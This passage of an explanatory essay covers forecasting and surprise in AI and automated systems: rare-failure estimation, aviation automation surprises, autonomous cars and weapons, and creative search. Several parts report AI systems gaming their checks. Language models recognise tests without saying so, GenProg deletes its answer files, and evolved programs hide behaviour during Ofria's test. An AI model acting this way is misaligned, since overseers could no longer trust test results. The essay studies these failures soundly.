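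If the search can miss a behaviour that appears ten times, the real threshold is higher. Even if it always finds such a behaviour, one just below the threshold could occur almost 29,000 times in a billion responses. OpenAI does not expect replay to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one message in 200,000. For rarer and more severe risks, it still relies on deliberate attempts to make the model fail.

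### Making rare failures common

*Importance sampling* can estimate lower probabilities by sampling from a version of the model that fails more often. Angell and colleagues create this version by adding a pattern to the model's internal calculations to push it towards harmful answers. They then collect answers from the unsafe version and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

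Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer to a query one time in 10,000, and the unsafe version gives it half the time. In 500 attempts, the original model has a 95% chance of never giving it. The unsafe version gives it about 250 times, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, the original model's rate. In practice, many harmful answers are possible, each with its own weight. The researchers needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with ordinary sampling.

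The method works only if the unsafe version fails in the same ways as the original. If the unsafe version almost never gives a harmful answer that the original sometimes gives, the estimate will usually be too low. The method also requires access to the model's internal calculations. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of an unsafe version, repeatedly shifting the sampling towards unfinished responses that seem more likely to end in failure. Their method also uses the model's internal calculations.

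An estimate for one query may be a poor guide to a slightly different one. When Angell and colleagues asked Phi-4, a model from Microsoft, for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated the chance of a harmful answer at about one in a million. For the riskiest of 25 rewordings, it was 19%.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use a method that needs only a model's responses and approaches a rare event in stages. One of the behaviours they studied is producing excessively long responses. They wanted to know how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would produce at least 20,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words.

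They began with 1,000 random prompts, and the longest tenth of the responses had at least 878 tokens. By making small changes to the prompts behind those responses, they generated new prompts that also led to at least 878. The longest tenth of this second group reached 1,719 tokens, and the longest tenth of a third group reached 8,118. In the fourth group, 33.5% reached 20,000. The probability for a random prompt is therefore

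0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

or about one in 3,000. This took 3,700 responses, among which ordinary sampling would have found only about one of that length.

The rate of one in 3,000 may not apply to prompts that users write. The researchers' software generated the test prompts from random numbers, using a small separate model to turn them into strings of tokens. Such strings need not resemble what people write, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of those sent to Claude. Replacing the separate model with another changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore call their figures "controlled reference measures", not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. The figures are still useful for comparing models on the same prompts.

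Replay, by contrast, uses realistic prompts but cannot estimate very low probabilities. Williams and colleagues suggest that future work combine the two methods by oversampling past conversations that are likely to cause problems, then correcting for the oversampling. Schwarzer and Niekum caution that deliberately producing many severe failures may itself be dangerous.

### When a model recognises a test

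All these estimates could be wrong if a model behaves differently in tests than in deployment. It might behave well in tests because it expects someone to check, or badly because it recognises that actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. They also searched its written reasoning for signs that it had recognised an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

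| Source of the record | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming, such as secret sabotage | Almost 100% | 26.8% |
| Tests of coding, mathematics and research ability | 99–100% | 0% |

The model seemed to rely mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Replayed conversations have few such clues because real users wrote the messages.

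The comparison leaves out one possible clue, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, whereas a new model has to continue an older model's. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that some models' conversations look more like tests than others', whichever model is judging. The difference remained after the judging model had rewritten up to the last nine messages. A new model might therefore find a replayed conversation more or less test-like than GPT-5.2 found its own.

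Models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. Li and colleagues asked 12 models to tell tests from real use and found discrimination scores between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. In each company's family, the newest model scored highest.

Recognising a test sometimes changes what a model does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. It is unclear how widely this applies. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

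A model that does not mention a test may still have recognised it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that when the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified tests 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions. A developer who looked only at disclosures would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

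A model's ability to recognise tests is a particular problem for extrapolation. If a model recognises every test query and behaves well as a result, all the measured elicitation probabilities will be too low, and so will any forecast extrapolated from them.

### What a forecast rate adds to a clean record

Suppose two models each answer the same 1,000 test queries once without a failure. By the rule of three, either could fail up to 3,000 times in a million queries. Their developers then measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces a failure. Model A has ten queries with a one-in-1,000 chance of failure, model B has ten with a one-in-10-million chance, and the risk from the other queries is negligible. If people send similar queries after release, A should fail about ten times in a million queries, and B about once in a billion. The developers could not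 have learned this from the original test results, which were the same for both models.

A forecast is also easier to prove wrong than an upper bound. The forecast for calculator hacking implied about 12 cases in 700,000 responses, but the actual rate implies about 246. Anyone who counted could see the mistake and look for its cause. An upper bound of 50 per 100,000 would have been correct, so nobody would have had a reason to investigate.

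A developer that has compared forecasts with results over several releases can use the past errors to estimate a safety margin. Suppose it can accept 20 cases of some misbehaviour per 100,000 responses, and its worst past forecast was too low by a factor of 21, as it was for calculator hacking. Then a forecast would be reassuring only if it were below about one per 100,000. Even that margin is uncertain while it is based on a single release with blinded forecasts, because the error could be larger for the next release.

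## Surprise in control settings

In a *control setting*, a system's actions immediately affect people, property or live systems, and people have to act on their forecasts of its behaviour before they can check them. A pilot leaves the throttle alone because she expects the automation to hold the aircraft's speed, and a cyclist pulls out because he expects the van behind him to slow down. If either is wrong, they may find out too late to do anything about it. With a chatbot, there is often time to correct for a wrong forecast, because a filter can hold back the answer or the reader can ignore it.

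### Automation surprise in the cockpit

An airliner's autopilot controls its flight path, and its autothrottle controls engine thrust. Each has several modes, and the same input can have different results depending on the mode. In one mode, for example, the autothrottle holds a chosen speed, while in another it leaves the speed to the pilot.

In *Automation surprises*, Sarter, Woods and Billings (1997) use the term for cases in which cockpit automation does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, explain that the problem starts earlier, when a pilot presses the wrong button or the automation changes mode in response to a pilot's action or sensor input. The crew then have a mistaken idea of what the automation will do. They seldom discover the mistake from the displays,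 and usually notice it when the aircraft flies past the point where it should have begun to descend, or through the altitude where it should have levelled off.

Woods and Sarter find that automation is most likely to surprise a pilot when it acts without an immediate command, the pilot does not fully understand it, and it gives little feedback about what it will do next. Even a deterministic autopilot can surprise a pilot who has lost track of its mode.

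Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, crashed at San Francisco on 6 July 2013 after its automation behaved in ways the pilots did not expect. According to the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the aircraft was too high on its approach, so the pilot selected an autopilot mode that he thought would bring it down faster. The aircraft began to climb instead because it was below the altitude set in the autopilot. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which switched the autothrottle to HOLD, a mode in which it does not control speed. None of the three pilots watching noticed the change.

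At 500 feet, the aircraft had slowed to 137 knots, the correct approach speed, but the engines were at idle and it kept slowing. The crew realised they were too low and too slow at about 200 feet, which was ten seconds from the ground at the rate they had been descending. They did not try to abort the landing until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away. It hit a seawall short of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died, and 49 were seriously injured.

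The autothrottle had worked as designed, and an engineer who knew its mode could have predicted that the speed would keep falling. The pilot told investigators he was "astonished" that it did not hold the speed, according to FlightGlobal, which also reports that other Boeing 777 and 787 pilots had misunderstood how the two systems interact. The NTSB put most of the blame on the crew, who it said had failed to monitor their speed properly, partly because they relied on automation. It also listed the complexity of the automation, and poor explanations of it in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training, among the contributing factors.

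Most automation surprises do no harm. In *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts (2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each pilot has about three a year. The typical pilot in the survey made 28 flights a month, so this is roughly one surprise every 110 flights. Fewer than 10% of the surprises put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as a wrong altitude, and only one damaged the aircraft.

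A second analysis of the survey, *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), finds that pilots noticed the surprise themselves in 89% of cases, while alarms revealed it in only 7%. This is weaker evidence of pilots' alertness than it looks, because the questionnaire asked them to recall the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", and they could not recall a surprise that nobody noticed. In 63% of cases, the pilots blamed a system malfunction. Because aviation systems are very reliable, the researchers treat this as a sign that the pilots had not understood the system. They may often be right, but they could not check this with the survey.

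Whether a surprise does harm depends largely on how much time is left. A crew at cruising altitude can usually take a minute to work out which mode they are in. Woods and Sarter point out that the work of understanding automation tends to increase when something else has already gone wrong and the crew have the least attention to spare. They also report that designers often responded to evidence of such problems by saying the system had "performed as designed". The autothrottle on flight 214 did perform as designed, but that only means its designers could have predicted what it would do.

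An AI agent that works on live systems could surprise its operator in the same way. Suppose a programmer believes an agent is connected to a test copy of a database and tells it to delete old records. If an earlier step had switched the agent to the live database, it could follow the instruction perfectly and still destroy customers' data. A clear display of which database the agent was using would help more than making its output more consistent.

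### Predictable and legible motion

People outside a machine usually cannot see its displays, so they have to judge what it will do mainly from how it moves. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, call a movement *predictable* if it matches what observers expect when they know the goal, and *legible* if it lets observers who do not know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. Their sense of "predictable" is narrower than Zhou and colleagues', which does not assume that the predictor knows the system's goal.

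Moving predictably can conflict with making the goal clear early. Suppose a robot's hand reaches for a green object that stands beside a red one. Someone who knows the target expects the hand to go straight there, but on that path, someone who doesn't know it may be unable to tell which object the hand is reaching for until it has nearly arrived. Curving away from the red object makes the target clear much sooner, but an informed observer would not expect that movement.

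Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, turn this into a calculation. They assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently. Each path has a cost C, such as its length, and a predictability score of

e^(−C)

To infer the goal, the observer uses Bayes' rule:

P(goal | movement so far) ∝ P(movement so far | goal) × P(goal)

A movement is more probable for a given goal if it is an efficient start towards that goal.

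For example, suppose a delivery robot faces two doors, both four metres ahead, with one three metres to the left and the other three metres to the right, so each is five metres away. The robot is heading for the right-hand door, but an observer considers both doors equally likely. Each metre travelled adds a penalty of one unit, and for simplicity the calculation includes only the shortest remaining path to each door.

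| First metre | Distance left to the right-hand door | Distance left to the left-hand door | Observer's probability for the right-hand door | Length of the whole path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight towards the door | 4.0 m | 4.8 m | 69% | 5.0 m |
| Sideways to the right | 4.5 m | 5.7 m | 77% | 5.5 m |

Moving sideways makes the robot's goal clearer, but it lengthens the path by about half a metre and cuts the predictability score by 38%.

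Dragan and Srinivasa tested their model on people with no experience of robots, using movements by a simulated dot, a two-armed robot and a human. Predictability and legibility conflicted in practice as well as in theory. Some exaggeration helped people infer the goal, but in *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), observers became significantly less confident about the robot's intent once its movement went beyond a certain limit. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore have the robot look for the most legible movement within that limit.

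Which property matters more depends on what the observer already knows. A passenger who has typed in the destination mostly wants the car to take the expected route, whereas a pedestrian at a crossing does not know whether the car will stop. If the car brakes earlier than it needs to, it may lose a little time, but the pedestrian can see sooner that it is giving way.

### What studies of drivers and pedestrians have measured

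Researchers who study people's reactions to automated cars do not always measure how well people anticipate what the cars will do. *Perceived Safety and Predictability of Human/AV Interactions* (Figalova, He and colleagues, 2023) summarises several measures used in SHAPE-IT, an EU-funded project.

In one experiment, people in a driving simulator supervised a car that steered and braked by itself. Other vehicles merged and braked in 18 different ways, and the participants pressed a sensor to show how risky each moment felt. The movement of nearby vehicles relative to the car explained most of the differences in their ratings. In a second experiment, sounds that signalled the car's manoeuvres helped people understand it, and they felt safer. But feeling safe is different from predicting correctly. In Schuff and colleagues' study of a text classifier, explanations changed how predictable the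 program felt without improving people's predictions.

In a third experiment, drivers worked on another task while a simulated car drove itself, and ten times they had to take over and overtake a slow vehicle. For half the drivers, a strip of lights around the windscreen showed the automation's current reliability on a scale from green through yellow and orange to red. Both groups drove similarly at first. In the second half, drivers without the lights handled the car more jerkily, while those with them drove at least as smoothly as before. The lights did not increase the drivers' mental workload. This suggests that better feedback can reduce the problem that Woods and Sarter describe in cockpits, though smoother driving in a simulator does not establish that there would be fewer crashes.

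In the project's work on pedestrians, the researchers built models that forecast where a pedestrian would walk and whether the pedestrian or the car would cross first. They scored the models partly by the average distance between the predicted and actual positions. A car needs such forecasts, but they do not show whether the pedestrian can predict the car. Figalova and colleagues suggest that a car that anticipates other people may itself be easier to anticipate, which is plausible but would need to be tested separately.

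### A proposal to add predictability to ISO 26262

In June 2026, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues proposed in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* that a car's safety assessment include how well other people can anticipate its behaviour. The engineers made the proposal as individuals, and ISO has not adopted it. Three of them work for Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck.

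ISO 26262 rates each hazard by its severity, by how often the vehicle is in the relevant situation, and by its *controllability*, which is how easily the driver can still avoid harm. Controllability runs from C0, generally controllable, to C3, difficult or impossible to control. Because a driverless car has no driver to rate, one proposal replaces the driver's ability with the car's ability to hand over to a fallback in time and other road users' ability to anticipate the car.

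Shinde and colleagues define predictability as how far affected road users can anticipate a vehicle's near-future behaviour "before they must commit to their own response". Under their definition, the forecast may use the vehicle's visible movement, its signals and the surrounding scene. This is far more specific than the definition in the ISO/IEC vocabulary. They suggest forecasts of three to five seconds in cities and propose four measures.

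| Measure | What engineers calculate | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity | How unusual a movement is, compared with a model of expected driving | Only 1% of expected movements are as unusual as this swerve |
| Clarity of intent | How sure an observer would be of the car's aim, and how soon | A pedestrian can tell that the car is stopping before she has to decide whether to cross |
| Consistency of signals | Whether the car's lights and movements agree | The car indicates left for three seconds and then moves left |
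| Kinematic surprise | How many abrupt movements have no observable or validated explanation | The car brakes hard on an empty road |

Clarity of intent is 1 − H/log n, where n is the number of actions a car might take next and H is the entropy of the observer's beliefs about which it will take. Suppose the car might either stop or drive on. If a pedestrian gives each a 50% chance, clarity is 0. If she gives stopping a 90% chance, clarity is 0.53.

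This score does not depend on whether she is right. A car that looked certain to stop and then drove on would score almost 1. Shinde and colleagues therefore add a check on timing, which uses the car's real aim. The observer must become confident of that aim early enough to respond:

time of confidence ≤ time of decision − time needed to respond

If the pedestrian has to decide four seconds after seeing the car and needs one second to respond, the car's real aim must be clear to her within three seconds.

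The worst of the four measures sets the car's predictability class, from P0 (best) to P3. The fallback has a class from T0 (best) to T3. The new controllability class is the number of the fallback class, plus one for P2 or two for P3, up to a maximum of 3. If a car has a perfect fallback but other people cannot anticipate its behaviour, it is T0 and P3, which gives C2. The engineers offer this rule only as an illustration.

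Shinde and colleagues present no road data, and someone would still have to set thresholds for each type of road user and situation. The model of expected driving could also include human drivers' bad habits. Shinde and colleagues also warn that if a company trains its car to score well on these measures, the scores are no longer independent evidence that people can anticipate the car.

### Hard braking with and without a visible cause

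Suppose an automated car brakes hard because a child is about to step out from behind a parked van. Another time, it brakes just as hard in free-flowing traffic with nothing in front of it, perhaps because it mistook a road sign for a vehicle. Shinde and colleagues count only the second case as a kinematic surprise, because the child is a valid explanation for the first.

When an autonomous car brakes for a child whom the driver behind cannot see, that driver sees only brake lights. His risk depends on what he can anticipate, however good the car's reason for braking. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 50 km/h, 15 metres apart, and can brake equally hard. Each second he takes to react uses up 14 metres of the gap. If he takes 1.5 seconds because the braking is unexpected, he needs 21 metres and hits the car. If he had seen the child and reacted in 0.7 seconds, he would need only 10 metres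 and would stop in time.

By the proposal's definition, the two stops are equally unpredictable to the driver behind. The kinematic measure combines whether people could anticipate a movement with whether it was justified. The conformity measure can have a similar problem. Shinde and colleagues list the closeness of pedestrians among the facts that the model of expected driving should use. If engineers give the model everything the car's sensors detected, it may rate the stop for the child as normal, even though the driver behind could not have expected it.

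An autonomous car should brake for a child who runs into the road, even if the driver behind doesn't expect it, because hitting the child is probably much worse than a rear-end collision. If a company penalised its car for every unexpected stop, the car might learn to hesitate in these cases. It would be better to record what each road user could have anticipated separately from whether the stop was justified, because justified and unjustified surprises need different remedies. The car can slow down gradually before it reaches a row of parked vans that might hide pedestrians, so that the driver behind can see it slowing and do the same. If the car brakes without cause, engineers have to fix the false detections.

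### Who must be able to predict what

The proposal for ISO 26262 concerns forecasts by strangers on the road. Most existing or proposed rules concern other people's forecasts.

| Rule or proposal | Who must be able to predict | What they must predict |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance of flight software | Engineers, before approval | How the program will respond to specified inputs |
| US directive on autonomous weapons | Commanders and operators | That an attack will stay within the intended targets, area and time |
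| Red Cross position on autonomous weapons | The weapon's user | The weapon's effects where it will be used |
| Negligence law | A reasonable person in the defendant's place | A risk of harm, though not the exact accident |

Flight software engineers trace each part of a program to a written requirement and run tests that give the same result every time. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, concludes in a research plan that these practices are unsuitable or infeasible for many kinds of AI. Randomness is only part of the reason. FAA slides (2024) describe "learned" AI, which stops learning before use, as producing deterministic algorithms. A neural network of this kind that recognises runways may give the same answer to the same image every time, but its engineers may still be unable to predict its answer to a new image.

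Engineers understand the logic of ordinary software, so they can often reason from the tests they have run to cases they have not tested. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) reports that experts at a 2024 seminar concluded that no theory yet allows this reasoning for learned models. For now, this limits such models to functions whose failure people can accept. Some of the experts favoured putting conventional software around a learned model to keep it within limits, although this gives up some of the benefit of using one. Even perfectly repeatable software meets only the engineers' need, since the autothrottle on flight 214 could have passed every such test and still have surprised the pilot.

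The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testing must show that a weapon works as anticipated in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt to it. The weapon must also complete its attack within a period and an area that match its operators' intentions. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions.

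Suppose an autonomous weapon searches a valley for enemy radars for 30 minutes. The operator should be able to predict that it will attack only enemy radars, only inside the valley and only within the half-hour, but need not know which radar it will attack or when. The enemy should not be able to predict its route. The operator's prediction also depends on knowing what else is in the valley. If a weather station there has a similar radar, a weapon that works exactly as it did in testing may attack it.

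The International Committee of the Red Cross places more weight on such effects. Its 2021 position called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also called for limits on the targets, duration, area and scale of use of other autonomous weapons, which would make their effects easier to foresee. The American directive has a department test and approve its own weapons, whereas the Red Cross wants international rules that would bind every country. The Red Cross's test is harder to apply, because a weapon may be predictable in an empty desert but not in a town, and someone has to decide how much predictability is enough.

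Negotiators may soon have to settle such questions. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to begin work on international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write the rules, and governments have not decided whether they will be binding (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026).

In negligence law, a person is generally liable only for risks that they foresaw or that a reasonable person in the same situation would have foreseen. Kraus, Boggess and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Computational Foreseeability*, want to calculate which risks are foreseeable for automated cars. They criticise manufacturers' current approach, which treats an event as foreseeable if it falls within limits derived largely from simulations. If no simulation included a child chasing a ball into the road, that event would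 count as unforeseeable, although any driver should expect it.

They propose using a formula that American courts apply to negligence. A harm is foreseeable if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of preventing it, P its probability and L the loss it would cause. They work through two invented accidents in which a child runs after a ball and a car hits the child.

| | Burden of the precaution | Probability × loss | Result |
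|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding car in a quiet street | 28,000 | 1,162,965 | Foreseeable |
| Car within the speed limit on a busy highway | 1,878,000 | 868,190 | Unforeseeable |

The burden is so high on the highway because if the car stopped suddenly, another vehicle would hit it from behind. That makes the accident harder to prevent safely, but not harder to predict. If stopping were as safe on the highway as in the quiet street, the highway accident would count as foreseeable under the same formula. The formula tests whether a precaution was worth taking, so an accident that a company predicted very accurately could still count as unforeseeable.

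Kraus and colleagues would compare a car with a reasonable automated car rather than with a human driver. An automated car may predict some movements better than a person can, but be worse at understanding a cyclist who tries to make eye contact. Someone would still have to decide what a reasonable automated car does in each situation, and they acknowledge that this problem is unsolved.

### Systems that keep learning after approval

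When regulators approve a system before use, they assume that it will still behave in much the same way afterwards. Smith (2022), in *Up and down the Pyramid of Predictability*, a blog post for a University of York programme on autonomous systems, pictures regulation as a pyramid. At its peak, engineers have checked every change to a system under all conditions, operators follow exact procedures, and liability is clear. This is unattainable for complex software, so regulators set a threshold of acceptable risk lower down. A product that crosses the threshold can go into use, but an accident, a new environment or a connection to another system can show that it no longer belongs above the threshold.

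Infusion pumps deliver drugs into a patient's blood. As their software grew more complicated, the United States recorded 56,000 incidents with them between 2005 and 2009, including injuries and deaths. The regulator responded by recommending more software checks and explicit safety cases, and by consulting manufacturers earlier in the design process.

Years may be enough time to respond to problems in a product that changes slowly, but a pump that learns from each day's doses could change overnight. Smith argues that regulators will have to keep assessing such systems as they adapt, and may need to resolve problems closer to real time. The FAA similarly warns that aircraft systems that learn in operation may end up "weakening their original safety profile", according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*.

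One answer is to let the pump collect data but not change its behaviour until engineers have tested the new version. This restores much of the value of approval, but patients wait longer for improvements. Another is to let the pump adapt within fixed limits, such as a maximum dose set by a doctor. A nurse could then predict that the pump will never exceed that dose, whatever it has learned. The doctor would also need to set a minimum so that the pump doesn't give too little. For some drugs, the safe range changes with the patient's condition.

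Learning can also cause surprises by making a system better. Suppose a nurse knows that the pump queries any dose above 5 mg, and relies on this to catch typing errors. The pump then learns that 8 mg is safe for most patients and stops querying it. It now raises fewer false alarms and may be more accurate overall. But if the nurse types 8 instead of 3 for a frail patient, she may assume the dose is right because the pump didn't query it.

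## Surprise in creative and exploratory work

Surprise can be useful in a *creative or exploratory setting*, where the purpose is to produce something new and someone can judge the output before it takes effect. A nurse wants no surprises from an infusion pump, but a novelist who asks a language model for ten plot ideas has wasted her time if she could have predicted them all. If nine of the ideas are bad, she can ignore them.

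### New, surprising and valuable

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the philosopher Margaret Boden calls an idea or object creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. An idea can surprise people in three ways. It may be unlikely, like a 100-to-1 outsider winning the Derby. It may belong to a familiar style, though nobody had noticed that the style allowed it, as when a street artist finds that her usual way of sketching can also capture the hint of a smile. Or it may have seemed impossible, because nobody could have thought of it without first changing the style.

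Shannon surprise depends only on an event's probability, so it describes an unlikely Derby result better than it describes the idea that seemed impossible. If a predictor gave that idea a probability of zero, the surprise would be infinite, but it would also be infinite for any nonsense the predictor had ruled out.

Surprise does not show that an idea is valuable. A computer can pair ideas at random forever, but people value a combination only if there is an intelligible link between the ideas. They also notice links that the author should have avoided. Boden notes that a joke in bad taste may be a real joke, but it also reminds people of someone's sorrow or humiliation.

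Whether a program can judge value for itself depends on the field. Boden's essay *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010) describes programs that make random changes to their own rules and build on the best results. In science, people can often define "best" clearly enough for the program to apply the definition, and biochemists use such programs to help design drug molecules. In art, a person still chose the best results at each round, because nobody could state aesthetic values precisely enough.

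Programs have since taken over some of this judging too. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an algorithm that used neural networks to decide which of its images were interesting. Its creators entered some of the images in a juried student exhibition at the University of Wyoming, where they were accepted and won an award. The jury accepted 35.5% of all submissions and gave awards to 21.3%.

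### AlphaGo's move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Google, which owns DeepMind, said that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game, which makes the move a surprise of about 13 bits for a predictor of human moves. Professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis (2026) says in *From games to biology and beyond* that, about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

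Improbability alone does not make a move good. On Google Arts & Culture, Hassabis points out that anyone can play an original move by playing at random, but that a move is creative only if it is also effective. In AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee, Lee played a brilliant move 78, which also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. AlphaGo answered with a mistake and lost. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) recounts that in the fifth game AlphaGo made another move that looked like a mistake but went on to win. Even experts could not reliably tell AlphaGo's brilliant moves from its blunders.

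They did not need to, because a bad move could at worst lose a game. If a robotaxi made a manoeuvre whose purpose became clear only a hundred manoeuvres later, the drivers around it would have to react long before then.

### Useful and unwanted surprises from the same search

*Digital evolution* searches for designs by imitating natural selection. A program copies its best designs with small random changes, scores the copies, and repeats the process with the highest-scoring ones. Lehman and colleagues collected 32 stories from researchers whose programs had surprised them.

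In one story, designers wanted a six-legged robot to have a large collection of gaits so that it could switch to another if it damaged a leg. They used an algorithm called MAP-Elites to search for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. The simulated robot managed to walk without any of its feet touching the ground, which the designers had thought impossible, by flipping onto its back and using its elbows.

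Other researchers used MAP-Elites to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box around a table. In one experiment, they disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm to push the box about clumsily. The algorithm found a way to hit the box so that the box forced the gripper's fingers apart and lodged firmly between them.

In both cases, the search produced behaviour that the researchers had thought impossible. The elbow walk was welcome because they were looking for unusual gaits. The forced grip overcame a restriction, and it could have caused an injury if engineers had locked the gripper to protect someone's hands. The algorithm keeps whatever scores well, and the score does not distinguish between assumptions that people are happy to see overturned and those they rely on.

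A search can also exploit a fault in its task. In 1997, Robert Feldt used digital evolution to design software that brakes aircraft landing on a carrier. The score rewarded low stress on the aircraft and pilot, and nearly perfect solutions appeared suspiciously fast. They applied a force too large for the computer's memory to hold, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded a very gentle landing.

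Babak Hodjat was similarly suspicious of a program whose job was to forward the right input signal, because it seemed to have too few rules to do so. He expected to find a fault in the scoring, but when his team tested the program on every possible case, it was right each time. It needed fewer rules because it made use of the order in which the software applied them. Feldt's and Hodjat's results both looked too good to be true, and the researchers had to investigate to find out that only Feldt's was.

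### Four conditions for accepting a surprise

These cases suggest four conditions that make a surprise acceptable:

- It concerns the content of the output, not the limits on it.
- Someone checks the output before it takes effect.
- People can undo a bad result.
- Those who bear the risk have accepted it.

In *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, Zhou and colleagues illustrate the difference between content and limits with a company that asks a language model to write a marketing speech from an outline. The company wants the content to be original, or even surprising. It also wants to predict that the speech will follow the outline, contain nothing offensive or biased, and persuade people to buy the product. An employee can check the speech for offensive remarks before anyone delivers it, but its effect on sales becomes clear only later.

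The list of limits may be incomplete. This one does not mention truth, so a speech could meet every requirement and still claim that a vitamin pill cures flu. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved lens system that met its formal specification but included a lens more than 20 metres thick. Whoever checks the output therefore has to look for faults that the list does not rule out.

Each of the following examples lacks only one of the four conditions.

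GenProg repairs other programs by digital evolution. In one experiment, it scored each attempted repair by comparing the output with correct answers stored in files. One attempt deleted the files, and the scoring software then gave perfect marks to that attempt and all the others. The researchers inspected the top-scoring repairs by hand before relying on them, could presumably restore the files, and had lost only their own time. The surprise was still unacceptable because the search had broken a limit by interfering with its own test, which made the scores meaningless. Such interference can also undermine the second condition.

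The owner of an online shop lets a program try new page layouts, but not change prices or products. She knows some layouts will be bad, but she can restore the old one in a minute. On Friday night, the program puts a large picture over the "buy" button. She doesn't notice until Monday, when she wonders why nobody has ordered anything. She could undo the change only once she knew about it, so checking the page that night would have saved the weekend's sales.

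Some surprises in creative work cannot be undone. Suppose a sculptor asks a program for an unusual design, studies it on a screen, approves it despite the risk and has a robot carve it from her only block of marble. At full size, it looks wrong in a way she missed on the screen. A cheap trial in plaster would have revealed the problem before the marble was carved.

People can accept the risk of a surprise without knowing what the surprise will be. Suppose a radio station has a computer program write a letter falsely telling a listener that he has won a holiday. The letter breaks none of the station's rules, a producer reads it before posting it, and the presenter tells the man the truth within the hour. He still has a fair complaint, because he never agreed to take part. A contestant who agreed to be on a prank show would not have that complaint, even if he didn't know what the prank would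 be. The bus passengers in Tallinn, like the listener, had not accepted the risk of a surprise, which in their case came from the delivery robot.

Human approval and the ability to undo an action matter less when the stakes are low. No person approved AlphaGo's moves, and it could not take them back, but its makers were willing to lose a game.

A check is also weaker if the system behaves differently while being checked, a problem in digital evolution as well as in language models. Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied themselves faster than their parents. The test's inputs never changed, and the programs evolved to recognise them and stop copying themselves during the test. Ofria then made the inputs resemble those of the normal environment. The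 programs evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so a program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing. He solved the problem by monitoring how fast the programs copied themselves in the normal environment.

### Proofs that nobody foresaw

The best check works however strange the output is. Mathematicians have one in Lean, a *proof checker*. Lean accepts a proof written in its formal language only if every step follows from the rules of logic and what is already established, so its designers did not have to anticipate the argument.

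In November 2026, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which includes a famous conjecture from 1859 about a function closely connected with prime numbers. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof came with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. A person reading one line a second without sleeping would need more than six months to finish. Lean can check every line, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement of the theorem means what they intended, which is much less work than reading the proof. If the statement is wrong, a flawless proof may establish the wrong thing, much as Feldt's braking software had a perfect score for the wrong behaviour.

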